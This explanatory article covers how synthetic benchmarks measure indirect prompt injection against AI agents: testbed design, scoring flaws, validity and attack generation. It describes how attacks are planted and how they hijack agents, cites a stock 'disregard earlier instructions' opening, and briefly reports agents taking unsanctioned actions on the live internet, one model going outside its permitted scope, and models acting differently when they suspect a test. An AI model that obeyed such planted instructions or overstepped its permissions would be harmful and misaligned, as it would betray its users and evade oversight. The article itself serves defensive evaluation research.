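# Synthetic security tests for AI agents: what their results show, and how to hold out attack wording and build decoys

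## What a synthetic security test for AI agents consists of

A synthetic security test for AI agents is a simulation in which testers plant malicious instructions where an agent will come across them, and count how often it obeys. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, a browser or a payment system. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle in which it works, where the model selects an action and the outcome informs its next decision. This cycle makes mistakes more harmful than they are in a chatbot, which produces a bad paragraph when tricked and usually does no further damage unless a person acts on it. A tricked agent can send a file or move money, and *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) points out that the altered files and accounts then feed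 into its later decisions.

The attack being tested is indirect prompt injection. An attacker who never talks to the agent places instructions in content, such as an email or a web page, that the agent reads while working for somebody else. The instructions are meant to make the agent serve the attacker instead of the user. The attack works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and outside text all reach the model as one stream, and the model has no formal way to tell which parts carry authority. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the attack as the latest form of an old computer security problem, the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

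### One case, from request to score

A synthetic testbed is a simulated environment with invented users, data, tasks and attacks. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a widely used one, *AgentDojo*, mainly at ETH Zurich. The following case is in its style.

A fictional user asks the agent how many appointments they have on 15 May and wants a summary of each. The user's calendar, inbox and cloud drive exist only as data objects in a Python program. The agent calls a calendar tool, which returns the day's appointments. The tester has added a paragraph to the description of one appointment, written to look like an urgent message from the user, with instructions to find a security code in the inbox and email it to an outside address before doing anything else.

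The agent may ignore the paragraph and summarise the day. It may send the code and still summarise the day, which an attacker would probably like best because the user sees a normal answer. It may also send the code but forget the summary, or get confused and do neither. When the run ends, two short functions check the result, and each returns yes or no. One compares the agent's answer and the state of the environment with what the user wanted. The other searches the simulated outbox for a message to the attacker's address containing the code.

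This example contains nearly every part of a testbed. The simulated applications, their data and their tools make up the environment. The request about 15 May is the user task. The appointment description is the injection point, a part of the data that an outsider could plausibly write, since anyone can send a calendar invitation. Stealing the code is the attacker's goal, and the planted paragraph is the attack text. The two checking functions are the scoring rule. The example lacks only a defence, which is anything a developer adds to resist injections. Debenedetti and colleagues tried several, including a classifier that aborts the run when it detects an injection and a filter that makes the agent pick its tools before it reads any outside data.

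Keeping the goal separate from the attack text lets a tester express the same goal in many ways, and the wording can greatly change how often the attack succeeds. When Debenedetti and colleagues addressed GPT-4o as "Claude" in one version of their attack, the success rate fell from 45.8% to 23.7%. They wrote the scoring rule as ordinary code because a language model acting as judge would also have to read the attack, and might obey it. Other testers accept that risk in exchange for flexibility. *INFUSE* (2026) combines coded checks with a model judge, whose rubric counts a run as compromised only if the injected text influences the agent's actions or decisions, not if the agent merely quotes it.

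AgentDojo pairs each user task with every attacker goal from the same environment, and each pair is one case. The number of cases has changed since 2024 because the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), a modified copy of the code, added goals involving bulk data theft, and the original project adopted them.

| Environment | User tasks | Goals (2024 paper) | Cases | Goals (version 1.2.1) | Cases |
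|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 35 | 949 |

The counts for version 1.2.1, except the number of Slack tasks, come from Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a reimplementation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. Its page lists 20 Slack tasks, which would bring the total to 944 cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the total as "over 900", and *SecPO* (2026) still used version 1.2.1 in October 2026.

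An AgentDojo score is nearly useless for comparison without a version number. The Slack environment made up 17% of the cases in 2024 and makes up 11% now, and attacks on GPT-4o in that environment succeeded 92% of the time. GPT-4o's average could therefore drop by several points without any change in the model. On the public leaderboard, GPT-4o has an attack success rate of 47.69% (300 of 629 cases). Inspect Evals re-ran the same model with the same type of attack and got 31.4%. Both the list of cases and the software around the agent had changed, and it's impossible to tell from the two figures alone how much each change contributed.

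### Four rates from one table

In an example with invented numbers, a tester pairs each of 20 user tasks with each of 5 attacker goals, which gives 100 attacked cases. The tester runs everything twice, once without a defence and once with a detector that aborts the run whenever it flags a tool output. The tester also feeds the detector 200 harmless tool outputs.

| | No defence | With detector |
|---|---|---|
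| User tasks completed, no attack present (of 20) | 16 | 14 |
| Attacked: user's task done, attacker's goal met | 24 | 3 |
| Attacked: user's task not done, attacker's goal met | 16 | 5 |
| Attacked: user's task done, attacker's goal not met | 46 | 37 |
| Attacked: neither | 14 | 55 |
| Harmless outputs flagged (of 200) | – | 12 |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Without a defence it is (24 + 16)/100 = 40%, and with the detector (3 + 5)/100 = 8%.
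- Benign utility is the share of user tasks completed when no attack is present: 16/20 = 80%, then 14/20 = 70%.
- Utility under attack is the share of user tasks completed when an attack is present: (24 + 46)/100 = 70%, then (3 + 37)/100 = 40%.
- False positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the defence treats as attacks, here 12/200 = 6%.

Papers define utility under attack in two ways. Debenedetti and colleagues count a case only if the agent completes the user's task without adversarial side effects. If meeting the attacker's goal is the only side effect, the undefended agent scores 46% by their definition and the defended one 37%. *RAISED* (2026) leaves out the side-effect condition, which gives the 70% and 40% above. On the same runs, the detector therefore lowers the score by nine points under the first definition and thirty under the second.

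A false positive rate of 6% applies to each output, so the chance of a needless abort grows with the number of outputs an agent reads. If the errors are independent, that chance is 12% for a task that reads two outputs and 67% for one that reads eighteen, which is the number of tool calls in AgentDojo's longest tasks. A similar effect seems to occur in practice. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured GPT-4o's utility under attack at 61% with no defence and 32% with a detector. The paper also criticises AgentDojo for cases where the injection overwrites information the user's task needs.

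If a test measures only attack success rate, a defence can score well by blocking legitimate work along with attacks. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that help run computer networks. Its simplest defence was a fixed rule that blocked the tool for changing a network's configuration. The rule cut unsafe actions from 82.5% of attacked runs to 5%, and the agents still did something useful in 94% of those runs. But when the agents were given 30 configuration changes that had proper approval, the rule blocked all of them.

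### Why testers invent the data

Privacy is one reason to test agents on invented data. An agent can only leak a secret if its environment contains one, and a real inbox is full of other people's secrets. In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the programmer Simon Willison describes a test by Google DeepMind's security team. To avoid exposing real secrets, the team gives the agent a fictitious conversation in which the user mentions a passport or social security number, followed by an email that the attacker controls.

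Safety is now a stronger reason to run these tests in a synthetic environment. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran hacking challenges with agents that had open access to the internet. Willison (2026) recounts in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* that the institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. In the worst one, an agent tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. Those challenges tested hacking ability with some of the developers' safeguards off, but a hijacked agent with real tools could do similar damage. *INFUSE* runs every case in an isolated container with restricted outgoing connections.

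Invented data also gives the tester known ground truth, because whoever planted the attacks has a complete list of them and can write an exact check for each goal. In a company's real mail, nobody can count the injections that everyone missed. Testers can also reset a simulation and run the same case from an identical starting state, with and without the attack, or with and without the defence, which they can't do with real correspondence.

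Synthetic tests also take less time and money than tests with human attackers. Adding one attacker's goal to AgentDojo's Workspace environment yields 40 new cases. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*, by contrast, reports on a public contest that drew 464 participants over three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes. Language models can write much of the filler data for a synthetic test. Debenedetti and colleagues generated some of theirs this way, though they inspected all of it by hand.

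### Three claims that a score may have to support

People use the same score to support claims of increasing strength: that defence A beats defence B on this test, that a defence resists attacks it has not seen, or that a deployed system is safe to some stated degree, for instance that fewer than one attack in a thousand will succeed. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, follows an established view in educational measurement that validity is a property of a proposed interpretation of a score, not of the test itself. On this view, AgentDojo can be judged valid or invalid only for a specific claim based on its scores.

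Three kinds of validity help determine what each claim needs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines them for trials with human participants, but they apply readily to synthetic security tests. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is named after. Internal validity is the degree to which a difference between two conditions comes from what the tester changed and nothing else. External validity is the degree to which a result holds beyond the tasks, settings, systems and, in security tests, attacks that were studied.

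All three claims depend on construct validity, which can fail unnoticed. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their own experiment, in which attacks seemed to succeed only when the agent's tool descriptions contained malicious instructions. This expected result was an artefact of their grading program, which received the label "poisoned" as an input and could record a successful attack only when the label was present. The same authorised use of two tools counted as harmless under one label and as a successful attack under the other. When they regraded the runs without the label, 58 supposed successes or hijacking attempts proved to be ordinary authorised work. Three real transfers of protected data and one unauthorised forwarding remained. Every run had been perfectly repeatable, but they note that this only reproduced the error.

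The claim that one defence beats another rests mainly on internal validity, which requires testing both defences on the same cases, with the same model and the same attacks. Even then, the ranking may not hold under other conditions. Shayoni and colleagues compared their blocking rule with a safety warning in the prompt. On the model Qwen2.5-7B, the rule left 4 unsafe runs out of 80, while the warning left 51. On Llama3.1-8B, the two performed about equally, with 4 unsafe runs for the rule and 3 for the warning.

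Whether an agent that resists the tested attacks would also resist unseen ones is a question of external validity. Results from a fixed set of familiar attacks provide little evidence that it would. CAISI found that its strongest existing attack hijacked an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases, while attacks that a red team developed for that model succeeded in 81%.

To support a claim about a deployed system, test results must generalize to other users, data and tools, and to attackers with their own ideas. The claim also requires facts that no testbed contains, such as how often anyone attacks the system and how much harm a successful attack would do. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on building agents and found that controlled evaluations are common, but evidence from sustained operation is more limited.

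A case from August 2026 shows that a strong test result doesn't mean an agent is safe to leave unattended. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to attack its coding agent, Claude Code, in "auto mode", where a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions. The firm used 72 scenarios held out from Anthropic, so the people who built the defence had no access to them. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the three newest models, which is good evidence about unseen attacks of the kinds the firm tried. Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. It relied on a booby-trapped archive whose contents the agent ran by accident. Willison conceded after a reader's objection that this isn't prompt injection in the classic sense, because the model never follows an attacker's instruction. The attack therefore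 doesn't contradict the firm's result.

### Average performance and the worst case

Attack success rate is an average over cases chosen by the tester rather than by attackers. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless", because attackers will look for the remaining 1% and need only one successful theft. He compares this with web application security, where 95% is a failing grade.

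How bad the remaining 1% is depends on what it consists of. If every attack has an independent 1% chance of working, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. If the 1% is a particular wording that always works, an attacker who finds it can succeed every time. Real agents seem to lie somewhere between. CAISI tried attacks for five goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% over 25. Independent attempts at 57% would have reached practically 100%, so attacks for some goals must have failed nearly every time. The average also combined goals of very different severity, from sending an innocuous email to running a malicious script.

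Some testers move part of the way towards the worst case by trying several attacks on each pair of user task and attacker goal, and counting the pair as lost if any of them works. *Render Before Reading* (2026) does this with seven templates on 130 AgentDojo pairs. If seven templates each succeed on 5% of pairs, the combined success rate is 5% if they all break the same pairs and 35% if they all break different ones. Gray Swan's contest went further by letting people invent their own attacks, and they made more than 272,000 attempts. Success rates for the 13 models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. A buyer should care about that seventeenfold difference in average success rate, but all the models failed the worst-case standard because participants broke each of them at least once.

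Willison's argument is strongest where attackers can retry easily and a single success does irreversible harm. It is weaker where attempts are difficult or the damage is easy to undo, and there a drop from 40% to 1% is worth having. However low the average gets, it is not a guarantee. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) reports a challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an agent by email, and all of them failed. Willison was impressed, but still advised against using such an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

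A claim about the worst case requires an argument about how the system works. One defence that Shayoni and colleagues tested, a policy gate, allows a configuration change only if a separate approval record matches the tool, the device and the exact change. It allowed no unsafe action in 240 attacked runs, but those runs show only that the true rate for such attacks is probably below about 1.6%. The gate's design is a better reason for confidence. The gate does not use claims about approval in the planted text, so no wording can get an unapproved configuration change past it as long as the attacker can't alter the approval records. Shayoni and colleagues assumed that condition and did not test it.

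## Building scenarios and scoring rules that do not distort the result

An attack success rate near zero can come from a strong defence or a weak test. In October 2025 Rishika Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran into this problem with their own defence, a "sanitizer" described in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. The sanitizer is a language model placed between the agent and its tools. It reads the user's request and each tool output, and removes anything that looks like an injection before passing the output on. They did no training and used the same short prompt throughout. With GPT-4o as the agent, the sanitizer cut attack success from 58% to 0% on AgentDojo, from 56% to 0% on a set of conversational tasks called τ-bench, and from 8.3% to 0.3% on InjecAgent, which gives agents prepared tool outputs. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), attack success fell from 67.5% to 16%.

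The sanitizer reduced benign utility on AgentDojo from 83% to 74% in the paper's main results, and to 68% in its detailed ones. Its perfect record also did not hold against more deceptive attacks that were revised to get past it, 30% of which got through in AgentDojo's Slack environment.

While running these tests, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found faults in AgentDojo, ASB and InjecAgent that had little to do with any defence. The faults come from decisions every testbed designer has to make, such as what the attacker can access and how to score the results.

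### What the attacker can write to

Some tests give the attacker so much power that an injection would be pointless. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) point out that anyone who controls the checkout page of a web shop can collect card numbers directly, without hijacking an agent. Their sandboxed benchmark runs working copies of the software platform GitLab and a forum modelled on Reddit. The attacker is an ordinary member who can open an issue or write a post, but can't change the layout, create pop-ups or edit what others wrote. There are 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project or changing the user's email address. Each goal comes with two user requests and two ways of presenting the injection, which makes 84 cases.

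Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, criticize AgentDojo for a similar reason. One of its injections sits in the main text of a website belonging to Dora, a harmless person. Dora is unlikely to attack her own readers, so the attacker must have broken into her site, and an agent can't tell whether the instruction is hers. In AgentDyn, an injection on a web page can appear only in an advertising banner, because anyone can buy one. AgentDyn also keeps web pages in HTML, where AgentDojo uses plain text, and includes some real details, such as GitHub's official email address, because an agent can use a sender's domain to help decide whom to trust.

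What the attacker is assumed to know also needs scrutiny. WASP's standard injections mention the user's request, which a stranger on a forum wouldn't know. When Evtimov and colleagues switched to generic injections, with a warning about injections in both agents' prompts, the share of runs in which the attack diverted the agent fell from 50% to 32% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23% to 7% for GPT-4o. A designer may have good reasons to assume a well-informed attacker, such as a colleague of the user, but the score then describes attacks by people with that knowledge.

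### Where the injection sits

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The injection replaces the bill's items, amount and account number. An agent that ignores the attack still can't pay the bill, so the scoring code records a failure that looks like damage done by the attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found several tasks with this flaw. In their corrected version, the bill stays intact and the injection follows it.

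The result also depends on where the attack text appears. An agent reads the descriptions of its tools before it reads anything the tools return, and an attacker who supplies a tool can write in both places. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo with identical text in one place or the other. Gemini-3-Flash obeyed 8.8% of attacks in tool outputs and 74.6% in tool descriptions, while GPT-4.1 obeyed 54.9% in outputs and 6.8% in descriptions. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that obeyed more attacks in outputs obeyed fewer in descriptions.

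Those two models are extreme cases. Sakib and colleagues calculated that testing tool outputs alone understates a model's vulnerability in its worse channel by a mean of 9.1 percentage points, but a median of only 1.4. Anyone can send an email that ends up in a tool output, whereas an attacker can supply a tool description only if the user or developer installs the attacker's tool. A company that writes all its own tools can therefore reasonably leave descriptions out of its tests. Leaving them out is risky for everyone else, because some defences worked much better against injections in outputs than against those in descriptions. These included repeating the user's request after each tool output and marking outside text with special characters.

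### What the user asked for

A vague request gives an attacker more opportunity. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by hand into three levels of precision for *AutoDojo*, a benchmark that rewrites its attacks in response to the defence. The table gives attack success at each level with AgentDojo's standard fixed attack and no defence.

| What the request settles | Example | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
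|---|---|---|---|
| The action and all its details | Change my address to the one given here | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| The action, with details left to outside content | Pay the bill in this file | 63.9% | 54.6% |
| Neither | Do everything on the to-do list at this web address | 87.5% | 83.3% |

Ma and colleagues argue that real requests mostly resemble the lower two rows, because people use agents to avoid spelling out details. If so, a benchmark full of precise requests understates the risk. The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests, because only the Banking environment has tasks at all three levels, so some of the gap may come from differences between environments.

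The bottom row also has a problem of definition. If a user tells the agent to do everything on a list and an attacker adds an item, an agent that carries out that item has arguably done as it was told. A scenario like this is a fair test only if the attacker's goal falls outside any sensible reading of the user's request.

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026), a StackOne benchmark covering 24 business applications, builds most of its scenarios around gaps in what the user has authorised. Across eight models, attacks succeeded in 32% to 81% of all scenarios. Two of the five attack types succeeded only 0% to 2% of the time on every model, because the user had set an explicit limit such as "update ONLY the description". A tester can therefore change a score substantially just by editing the user's instruction.

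Tasks also differ in whether the agent can plan everything in advance. Li and colleagues report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn do, and they are longer.

| Average per user task | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available | 19.9 | 33.3 |
| Steps | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Applications involved | 1.4 | 3.2 |

This change lowers the scores of defences that commit the agent to a plan before it reads any outside data. CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program, completes 54% of AgentDojo's tasks when there is no attack. On AgentDyn it completes none, and no attack succeeds either. Li and colleagues conclude that such defences are far from ready for deployment. But every AgentDyn task needs replanning, so CaMeL was almost certain to score zero, and the benchmark is as unbalanced as one in which hardly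 any task needs replanning. A buyer would need to know what share of their own tasks needs it.

AgentDyn also includes a kind of decoy, harmless instructions that the agent must follow to finish its task. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is still less complex and varied than real environments, and that its attacks are weak against the newest models. They designed it mainly to measure lost utility, and its attack success rates deserve less weight.

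Whether the agent may stop and ask its user a question is also part of the request, but it is easy to overlook because it is set in the developer's instructions. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under AgentDojo's default prompt, but the records showed that it had often held back from vaguely described payments. The researchers then told the agent that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. Li and colleagues added a similar instruction because their agents kept stopping for confirmation. Without such an instruction, a tester may mistake an unfinished run for resistance to the attack. But adding it means testing an agent that can't ask its user anything, and in many products asking is a safeguard. Running a sample of cases with and without the instruction would show how much of the security comes from asking.

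### Which tools the agent has

ASB contains 400 cases in which the agent divides a request into two parts and picks tools for each. Before the agent reads the injection, the benchmark's code adds the attacker's tool to the selection, whether or not the agent chose it. The attack therefore only has to get the agent to call the tool, which the benchmark counts as a success.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from the full list of tools, which still included the attacker's. The attack success rate against an undefended GPT-4o agent fell from 67.5% to 9.25%. They give the starting point as 73.58%, but their detailed results show that this figure belongs to an agent with a defence that marks outside text. They conclude that most of the original attack success came from the benchmark, but this holds only for GPT-4o. The same correction lowered the rate for Llama 3.3 70B only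 from 62.6% to 52.9%, so that model chose the attacker's tools about half the time even when it was free to choose others.

The number of tools can matter as much as their origin. A GPT-4o agent completed 53% of AgentDyn's attack-free tasks without a defence, but only 7% with Progent, which grants and withdraws permission for individual tools as the agent works. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger set of tools, because small errors in the permissions accumulate over a long task until nearly every useful tool is blocked.

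### What counts as success

The sanitizer's remaining 16% attack success rate on ASB came from the scoring rule, which counted every call to some harmless attacker tools as a successful attack. Text recommending these tools looks innocent, so the sanitizer left it in place. InjecAgent has a milder version of this fault, since it includes injected requests that could pass for ordinary content in a reply to the user's question.

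Even when a goal is clearly harmful, the tester has to decide how far the agent must get for an attack to count as successful. Evtimov and colleagues used a model to judge whether the attack had diverted the agent from the user's task, and code to check whether the agent had completed the attacker's goal. OpenAI's o1 was diverted in 86% of cases and completed the attacker's goal in 17%. The other agents completed it in 6% or fewer. The researchers call this "security by incompetence" because most of the goals took several steps and the agents weren't skilled enough to complete them.

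That protection disappears as agents improve, and they have improved a great deal since 2025. AgentDyn shows how misleading it can be. Undefended Llama 3.3 70B completed 10% of the user tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 11.9% of the time. A version of the same model trained to resist injections completed 55%, and attacks succeeded 9% of the time. The small difference in attack success hides most of the gain, because the undefended model could do little for either the user or the attacker. WASP also covers only two sites and few kinds of injection.

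Reporting diverted and completed attacks separately solves most of this problem. *Render Before Reading* similarly uses a strict rule, which counts an attack only if it achieves the attacker's exact goal, and a relaxed rule, which also counts attempts with wrong or missing details.

Scoring rules for the user's task can also distort the result. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice. The check requires exactly one new message in Alice's inbox, so an agent that sends a good summary and one extra message fails. ASB checks only whether the agent called the expected tools, in any order, so Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% by calling every available tool at each step. InjecAgent doesn't measure utility, so it can't detect over-blocking.

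In AgentDojo, Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved the injections that had overwritten data and rewrote the strict checks. The table shows GPT-4o's results before and after these changes, under an attack that names the tool the agent should use.

| Defence | Utility under attack, original | Corrected | Attack success, original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 72.2% | 34.2% | 34.3% |
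| Sanitizer | 68.0% | 72.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 69.9% | 79.9% | 23.7% | 22.4% |
| Injection detector | 32.0% | 39.7% | 14.0% | 15.5% |

Attack success barely changed after the audit's correction, so older AgentDojo results are still fairly reliable for security, but not for utility. On the original benchmark, an agent under attack seemed to finish seven points more of its work with the sanitizer than with no defense. After the correction, the sanitizer's lead is 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs.

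The averaging method and the choice of scenarios also affect the headline figure, without changing any single verdict. The percentages above are averages of AgentDojo's four environments, weighted equally. Workspace has well over half of the cases and the lowest attack success, so counting every case equally would lower the undefended agent's 34.2% to about 23%. Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept 215, all of which had produced at least a partial success against Claude Haiku 4.5. They acknowledge that this inflates the absolute rates and ask readers to rely on the ranking of models. But the selection also counts against Haiku in the ranking, because its failures decided which scenarios stayed.

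### Checking a judge's verdicts

When an attack's goal involves changing the environment, the safest way to score it is with code that inspects the environment's final state. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* used AgentDojo partly because its checks distinguish tool calls that changed something from ones the model hallucinated. Other outcomes, such as whether a reply passes on a misleading link as advice, are hard to check with code, so testers use a language model to judge them.

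One way to check such a judge is to have a second model grade the same runs. Dingeto and Leeney used Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge and had GPT-5.4 regrade 178 attempts. The two agreed on whether harm had occurred in 164 of them, or 92.1%. Some agreement would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is about 50%, so kappa is roughly (0.92 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.84, which is high. Of the 14 disagreements, 11 were attempts that GPT-5.4 judged harmful and Haiku passed, and 3 were the reverse. If GPT-5.4 was right every time, Haiku's verdicts understated attack success in this sample by 8 attempts, or 4.5 percentage points. Haiku was also the attacker and the agent in all 178 attempts, so the check is weaker evidence of how well it judges other models.

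Two models can miss the same problem, and only human review or a check of the environment's state will reveal it. Graders written in code also need human checks. *SecOPD* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, includes a hand review of 46 mathematics problems that the original model got right and the trained model apparently got wrong. In 12 of them, the trained model's answer was correct but the grading code had misread it. Only 4 were real reasoning errors.

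For an injection test, it is sensible to start with the goals that code can check, have the judge score those runs without seeing the code's result, and count its false positives and false negatives. People can then label a sample of the runs that code can't score, including some on which all the automatic graders agree. Neither the labellers nor the judge should know which runs had a defence, or which carried an attack label like the one that misled Ahmed and Abbas's grading program.

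### Whether models recognise the test

An agent that realises it is in a simulation might behave more carefully than it would with a real inbox. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens in injection tests, and the closest experiments from 2026 concern other kinds of safety test.

*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. Where their reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19% of hazardous episodes that consisted of a single exchange, and in 6% of those in which they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. It may have acted more safely because it thought it was being tested, but more blatant hazards may have caused both the suspicion and the caution. In one episode, a model noted that it might be expected to refuse, but it decided that it was probably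 expected to pour the liquid and did so.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reconstructed a real incident involving OpenAI's agents and found that models often described the task as a test. One model, GLM 5.2, concluded that its capability was being tested and took this as a reason to try methods outside its permitted scope. The authors don't think this recognition was the main cause of the behaviour they saw, and note that OpenAI's agents had also recognised a test environment during the original incident.

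These remarks are hard to count. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) searched 1,680 runs for telltale words, but a manual review found that most matches were ordinary talk about the task, such as a mention of a simulated service. Some developers encrypt their models' reasoning, so outsiders cannot search it. In an injection test, an agent that remarks on a suspicious instruction in an email may have recognised an attack, as it should, without suspecting a test.

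The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took tasks from the institute's real use of a coding agent and ran them through the test software. If a model calls such ordinary work a test, it is reacting to something in the test environment. An injection tester could do the same with attack-free requests, then add the injections and see whether the model calls the work a test more often. Until somebody publishes such a comparison for a range of agents, the size and even the direction of the effect that suspecting a test has on attack success rates remain unknown.

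### Checks before trusting a score

- **Access:** Name the person who could have written each injection and how they got it there. Dora's website fails this check.
- **Solvability:** Confirm that an agent that ignores the injection can still finish the task, which was impossible with the overwritten bill.
- **Channel:** Repeat some cases with the same text in every place the assumed attacker can reach, since models can swap ranks between tool outputs and descriptions.
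- **Requests:** Report attack success by level of precision, and include tasks that need replanning in about the proportion that users will bring.
- **Tools:** Let the agent make its own selection. ASB's forced additions multiplied GPT-4o's attack success by seven.
- **Harm:** Remove attacker goals that would not hurt the user, such as calls to ASB's harmless tools.
- **Trivial agents:** Score one agent that does nothing and another that calls every tool. If either does well overall, the scoring rule has the fault of InjecAgent or ASB.
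- **Incompetence:** Count diverted agents separately from completed attacks, so that clumsy agents don't pass for secure ones.
- **Verdicts:** Have people regrade a sample from the model judge and from the code, which can misread correct answers.
- **Recognition:** Run ordinary tasks through the test software and count how often the agent calls them a test.

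## Generating attacks and counting how many are distinct

Once the scoring rules and scenarios are sound, a tester needs attack text to plant in the scenarios. This text usually comes from fixed templates, language models prompted to write attacks, attacker models trained by reinforcement learning, or human contestants. In reinforcement learning, the attacker model writes many attacks, a program checks which ones hijacked the agent, and training makes the model more likely to write text like the successful ones.

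Any of these sources can yield thousands of attacks, but the total is a poor measure of what a test covers. An attack's technique is the way it persuades the agent, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and its wording is the particular text. A test with seven thousand differently worded attacks could try only three techniques against a defence.

### Four sources of attacks

| Source | Cost | Variety | Realism | Characteristic fault |
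|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | One agent run per case | A few techniques in unchanging words | Recognisable stock phrases | Developers of defences already know them |
| Prompted language model | Often dozens of runs per case | Depends heavily on the techniques listed in its prompt | Fluent and fitted to the scenario | May refuse to write attacks |
| Trained attacker model | Thousands of runs in training, then few per case | Many wordings, often few techniques | Fluent, sometimes with irrelevant padding | Repeats whatever worked first |
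| Human contestants | Prizes and weeks of organising | Ideas from many people, with much reuse | Real human attackers, steered by the prize rules | Too slow to supply training data in bulk |

A template is fixed wording into which the tester inserts the attacker's goal. Templates take little effort to use and anyone can repeat them exactly, but a defence can be trained to recognise the wording. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) added a familiar opening that tells the agent to disregard its earlier instructions. This raised attack success on an undefended Llama model from 31% to 46%, but it also raised the share of attacks that Meta's Prompt Guard detector caught from zero to 100%. *Learning to Inject* (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a large model hardened against injections. Template attacks all failed, while a trained attacker succeeded 21.88%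 of the time, so a test built only from templates would have missed the model's weakness.

A language model prompted to write attacks can tailor each one to its scenario and revise it after a failure. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* used TAP, in which one model writes several variants, a second model scores how close each came to working, and the search continues from the best. The attacker's prompt included a catalogue of known techniques. More capable attacker models wrote better injections, but those with safety training sometimes refused to write any. If a tester doesn't count these refusals separately, they will look like attacks that the defence stopped.

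Revising attacks can take many queries. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) counted the queries that different methods needed to attack 1,700 text-processing cases. TAP averaged 48 queries per case, and a method that rewrites attacks from a list of injection techniques averaged 114. PISmith, their trained attacker, used 15,000 queries in training and then ten per case, so its total falls below TAP's after about 390 cases. Against a hardened 8-billion-parameter model, 87% of PISmith's single attempts succeeded, compared with 11% of TAP's. But the comparison probably favours training, because all these methods used the same small model as the attacker, and a prompted attacker improves a lot with a stronger model.

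OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained with as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. In a copy of a public contest for human attackers, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts each side made, so part of the gap may come from GPT-Red trying more times. An early version of GPT-Red also found what OpenAI calls a novel class of attack, which imitates the agent's own reasoning and worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. Trained attackers can therefore discover new techniques as well as rephrase known ones.

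A trained attacker may work against only some models. The attacker that Wen and colleagues trained against GPT-4o succeeded 70% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B but only 1% of the time against GPT-5. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that a model resists attacks if those attacks were developed against a different model.

The rules of a contest affect which attacks people submit. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest with a first prize of $8,000 and another $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. Anyone who found a shorter one could take over the $200. Real attackers have no such reason to be brief, so a collection gathered this way will probably contain too many short attacks.

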